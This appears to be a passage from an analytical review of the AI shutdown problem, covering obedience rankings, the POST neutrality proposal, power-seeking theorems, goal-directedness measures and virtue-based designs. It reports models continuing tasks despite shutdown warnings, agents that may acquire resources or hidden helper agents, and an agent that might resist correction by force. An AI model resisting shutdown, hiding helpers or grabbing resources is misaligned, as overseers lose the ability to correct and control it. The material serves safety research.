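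Benavoli and colleagues let the human answer that two options are incomparable, and let the robot learn several utilities. They prove that deferring to a rational human is then never dominated. This doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer, because it may have other undominated actions and be free to choose any of them. If the human makes mistakes and the robot is certain of her utilities, deferring is always dominated, even when incomparability is allowed. The robot's uncertainty therefore matters at least as much as whether its preferences leave some options incomparable.

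One proposal for making a robot obey shutdown instructions is to rank its options lexicographically, comparing obedience first and the value of its tasks second. Adding a bonus for obedience to the value of the tasks doesn't work as well. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 10 for following an instruction to shut down or stay on, and each task is worth up to 4. It will obey if disobeying would let it finish only one task, but it will disobey to finish three tasks worth 12. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus makes all obedient options equally good, so the robot has no reason to prefer useful work to useless work.

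Like any lexicographic order over single utilities, this one ranks every pair of options. It gives up continuity, whereas POST gives up completeness. Benavoli and colleagues note that a designer could combine the two. They also acknowledge that a robot that gives absolute priority to not killing anyone may refuse to drive, because driving always carries some risk. They think a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid most of this problem. But if the first level becomes the probability of obeying, the robot should spend any amount of effort raising it from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent, for instance by testing its off switch all day.

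The model also takes the human's instruction as given. A robot that expects to help her more by staying on may still try to talk her out of telling it to shut down.

### How hard is the shutdown problem?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) asks whether people could shut down an agent on request if its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He doubts that the existing arguments show that shutdown would be seriously difficult in these cases, which matter most.

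Thorstad mainly objects that Thornley's theorem leaves out the request to stop. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it than not, but may still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent that would rather stay on may change its mind when someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad grants that agents won't always do what people want, but thinks this is far from showing that they would ignore an emphatic warning about a catastrophe.

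He is similarly critical of *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Their proof relies on swapping rewards. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 5 once for shutting down, or 0.1 for every step it stays at a dock, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying is worth 1 in total, so shutdown is better. If we swap the two rewards, staying is worth 50 and shutting down 0.1. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that doesn't, and it has more of them when there are more places like the dock. If training is equally likely to produce any of these reward functions, most agents will avoid shutdown in a new situation.

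Thorstad rejects that assumption of equal likelihood, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one. He is also cautious about the experimental evidence. In tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models kept working through a list of maths problems after a shutdown warning in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to comply cut this to 2 per cent or less for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. None of the tasks could cause serious harm.

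These are good reasons to want better evidence, but they apply less to POST than to the theorems. Thornley and colleagues present neutrality as a backup in case an agent has learned the wrong preferences. An agent that cares about human wishes may not need it, but the backup can be worthwhile even if wrong preferences are unlikely, as long as they are possible and would do enough harm to justify it.

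Thorstad also criticizes the premium, meaning the value an agent gives up by being neutral. Even if pressing the delay button lets a neutral agent collect far more coins, it presses the button only half the time, and its loss grows without limit as the number of coins increases. When nearly all the value is in the longest possible trajectory, the agent gives up about half of the value if there are two possible lengths and about nine tenths if there are ten.

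This criticism is correct in a grid. Outside a grid, an agent that follows Neutrality+ takes the chances of shutdown as given and works well within them, so it loses only what it could have gained by influencing them. An operator who wants the agent to run longer can leave it on. The loss remains when nobody is there to do so, such as when a timer is about to switch off a robot at a remote site in the middle of a useful job.

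### Resources

The strongest objection to hoping for modest behaviour from a partial order is that an agent guided by one will still acquire a resource if every plan without it is dominated. Suppose a second battery would let the survey robot take a new route, G, with a score of (5, 5). G is no worse than any other route on either count and better on at least one, so it dominates all five. A robot that maximises areas plus samples will fetch the battery, since G totals 10 and the best other route totals 6. The robot with the designer's rule will fetch it too, because G dominates every route available without it.

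Partial orders differ from sums only when getting the resource makes the result worse on some criterion. If fetching the battery means one fewer area, the result is (4, 5), which is incomparable with A+ and its (5, 1). The robot may then go without the battery, whereas the maximiser still prefers a total of 9 to 6. Likewise, if the battery belongs to someone else and the designer adds a criterion for taking other people's property, theft becomes incomparable with honest routes but is still allowed. To exclude theft, the designer has to rank that criterion above the others, as in a rulebook.

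Electricity, money and computing power, like the battery, help with almost any objective. This is another reason to doubt Eckersley's conjecture about agents with uncertain objectives.

POST removes an agent's incentive to spend resources on gaining time before shutdown, but not its incentive to acquire other resources. Asked whether a POST agent might create other agents to work for it, one of the researchers behind *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST alone doesn't rule this out. The agent would create them if they helped enough regardless of how long the run lasted. The researcher adds that exact copies would also be neutral about when they are shut down, and that the agent wouldn't spend resources hiding them to avoid shutdown, so people could notice and intervene.

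The second point is weaker than the first. If people would respond to discovering the helpers by deleting them and leaving the original agent running, discovery would lower the agent's performance at every length. The agent would then have a reason, unrelated to shutdown, to use resources to keep the helpers secret.

### Faulty criteria and unpredictable choices

A partial order gives little protection when the designer forgets a criterion. Suppose the robot's criteria leave out nesting birds, and route H, which crosses their nesting ground, scores (6, 4). H dominates A+, A, B, C and D, so the robot takes it every time, just as the maximiser does.

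The two robots may behave differently when a criterion is faulty. Suppose a broken sensor reports nine samples on route D, which really has one. The reported score of (1, 9) adds up to 10, so the maximiser takes D on every trip. Under the designer's rule, D now dominates B but is incomparable with A+ and C. A robot that picks at random from A+, C and D takes D a third of the time. The error does less damage here because a fault in one criterion can make a bad option permissible but not compulsory.

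Vamplew and colleagues recommend keeping the criteria separate, partly for safety. This also makes it easier to add a criterion that somebody forgot, but each addition weakens the guidance because one option is less likely to dominate another by scoring better on every criterion. If two options have independent random scores on $d$ criteria, the probability that one dominates the other is $2^{1-d}$, which is one half for two criteria and about 0.2 per cent for ten. A robot with ten unrelated criteria would therefore rarely have to avoid either option.

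The agent would also be hard to predict, because the ordering doesn't determine which undominated option it will take. A selection rule fixed in advance would narrow this down, but without one, an overseer would struggle to notice a fault. Suppose a robot is meant to choose between east and west by coin toss but has developed a preference for east. Five trips east in a row might make the overseer suspicious, but a robot that works properly has a one-in-sixteen chance of making five trips in a row in the same direction.

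### Telling the two apart from outside

In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how well a supposed goal predicts an agent's behaviour. For a single choice, the measure represents the goal as a utility function $u$ and models the agent as choosing each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$. When $\beta$ is zero, the modelled agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it chooses the best option more reliably. The score uses the $\beta$ that best predicts the real agent's choices. It is the average logarithm of the probability the model gives to those choices, minus the logarithm of the probability that random guessing would give.

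With five routes to choose from, the highest possible score is $\ln 5$, or 1.61. A robot that always takes A+ gets this score if the supposed goal is areas plus samples. A robot that chooses evenly among A+, B and C gets only 0.11 for the same goal, but 0.51 for a goal that counts those three routes as equally good and the other two as equally bad. A robot with a complete ranking in which the three are tied could behave the same way, so in this choice the measure can't distinguish ties from gaps.

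Several choices give better evidence than one about whether a robot's preferences fit a single scale. Suppose a robot faces three pairs of options equally often. It chooses evenly between A and B, chooses evenly between A+ and B, and always takes A+ over A. The best-fitting single scale, with the same $\beta$ for every pair, predicts that the robot will take A+ over A 82 per cent of the time and B over A 68 per cent of the time. The actual rates are 100 and 50 per cent. Based on the small-improvement argument, we would expect a persistent mismatch of this kind if the options were incomparable.

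But the mismatch disappears if the utility function is allowed to depend on which other options were available, so the result depends on which goals the observer considers. In 2025 Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard went further and argued that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. An observer who fixes the candidate goals in advance can still test whether a single scale over routes predicts a robot's choices, and for this robot it doesn't.

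### Practices and virtues instead of goals

All the agents described so far rank outcomes or trajectories, completely or in part. *After Orthogonality*, a February 2026 essay in The Gradient, rejects this starting point, arguing that rational people don't have goals and rational AI systems shouldn't either. In its account, people act well by taking part in practices such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice is a network of actions, habits, standards and resources that sustains and develops itself.

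The essay's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes good mathematics as, in part, mathematics that leads to more good mathematics. A mathematician who cares about the subject tries to advance it by doing it well. The essay calls this "promote x x-ingly". Scientists who use fraud or bribery to spread what they believe is true promote science, perhaps effectively, but not scientifically. If all scientists did this, science would lose the process by which good work wins out over bad.

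A practice is stable only if good work now leads fairly reliably to good work later. There are odd exceptions. If a billionaire promised mathematics a fortune on condition that a great mathematician did some long division, the long division would be the most useful mathematics to do, but not the best. The essay claims only that the best mathematics and the most useful mathematics usually coincide, provided the mathematician chooses among mathematical actions.

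That restriction makes the view somewhat like a partial order. According to the essay, someone who does philosophy may need to compare different ways the subject could develop from here, but not whole worlds containing separate philosophical traditions. On this view, any answer to whether to fill the universe with copies of classical Greek philosophy would be arbitrary. The ordering compares options only within one continuing practice, just as POST compares them only within one length and MAP-Elites only within one cell.

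Kindness and honesty have no field of their own, so the essay uses a different rule for them. For kindness, the agent adds two scores, one for how kind an action is and one for how much kindness it can expect from itself later. Both scores have upper limits, and the second limit is lower, for example 3 instead of 10.

| Action | Kindness now | Expected later kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a colleague patiently | 10 | 1 | 11 |
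| Help a little brusquely, and learn to help better | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Betray the colleague for a post with great power to be kind | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The agent accepts a small lapse for the sake of the future but refuses a large one, however much good it expects to result. The same rule would permit a long series of small lapses, each of which loses one point and is expected to gain two.

This rule gives every action a number, so it leaves no gaps. The Gradient concedes in a note that one can describe such deliberation as maximising expected utility, though with an unnatural-looking utility function. The virtuous agent's utility depends greatly on whether a good result comes about through its own honest action or its own fraud, whereas an ordinary maximiser's utility depends little on this.

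An agent that maximised its lifetime willingness to accept correction would have a reason to stop people from making it less willing, by force if necessary. An agent that practised accepting correction would also care about its future willingness, but wouldn't deceive or fight anyone to protect that willingness.

The essay makes a weaker claim about resources. An AI mathematician that influences the future only through excellent proofs has no use for bribery. But opening a programming tool seems to be part of doing mathematics, and it is less clear why harvesting the Earth for computing power isn't. The essay suggests that separate "support practices" should handle supplies, but notes that a devoted support agent might harm everyone outside the practice it serves. The essay relies on virtues such as kindness and honesty to prevent this.

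Much therefore depends on what those words mean. A commenter on *aligning to virtues*, a LessWrong post with a similar proposal, asks whom an AI should be kind to and what it owes a duty to, since one can dutifully serve the worst person or system as well as the best. The essay's appendix suggests that a language model could rate actions for a virtue and that experts could help improve its ratings over time. That might make the ratings more consistent, but the experts would still have to decide whose interests count.

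A reader commenting on The Gradient's *the reasonable effectiveness of virtue* raises a different objection: under the framework, outsiders degrade a practice by imposing their own standards on it, yet the framework would impose human standards on machines. This objection is strongest if machines have practices of their own. The closest example so far may be the towers and ground figures that language-model agents made on Cloos and colleagues' island, though training on human writing had already shaped those models.
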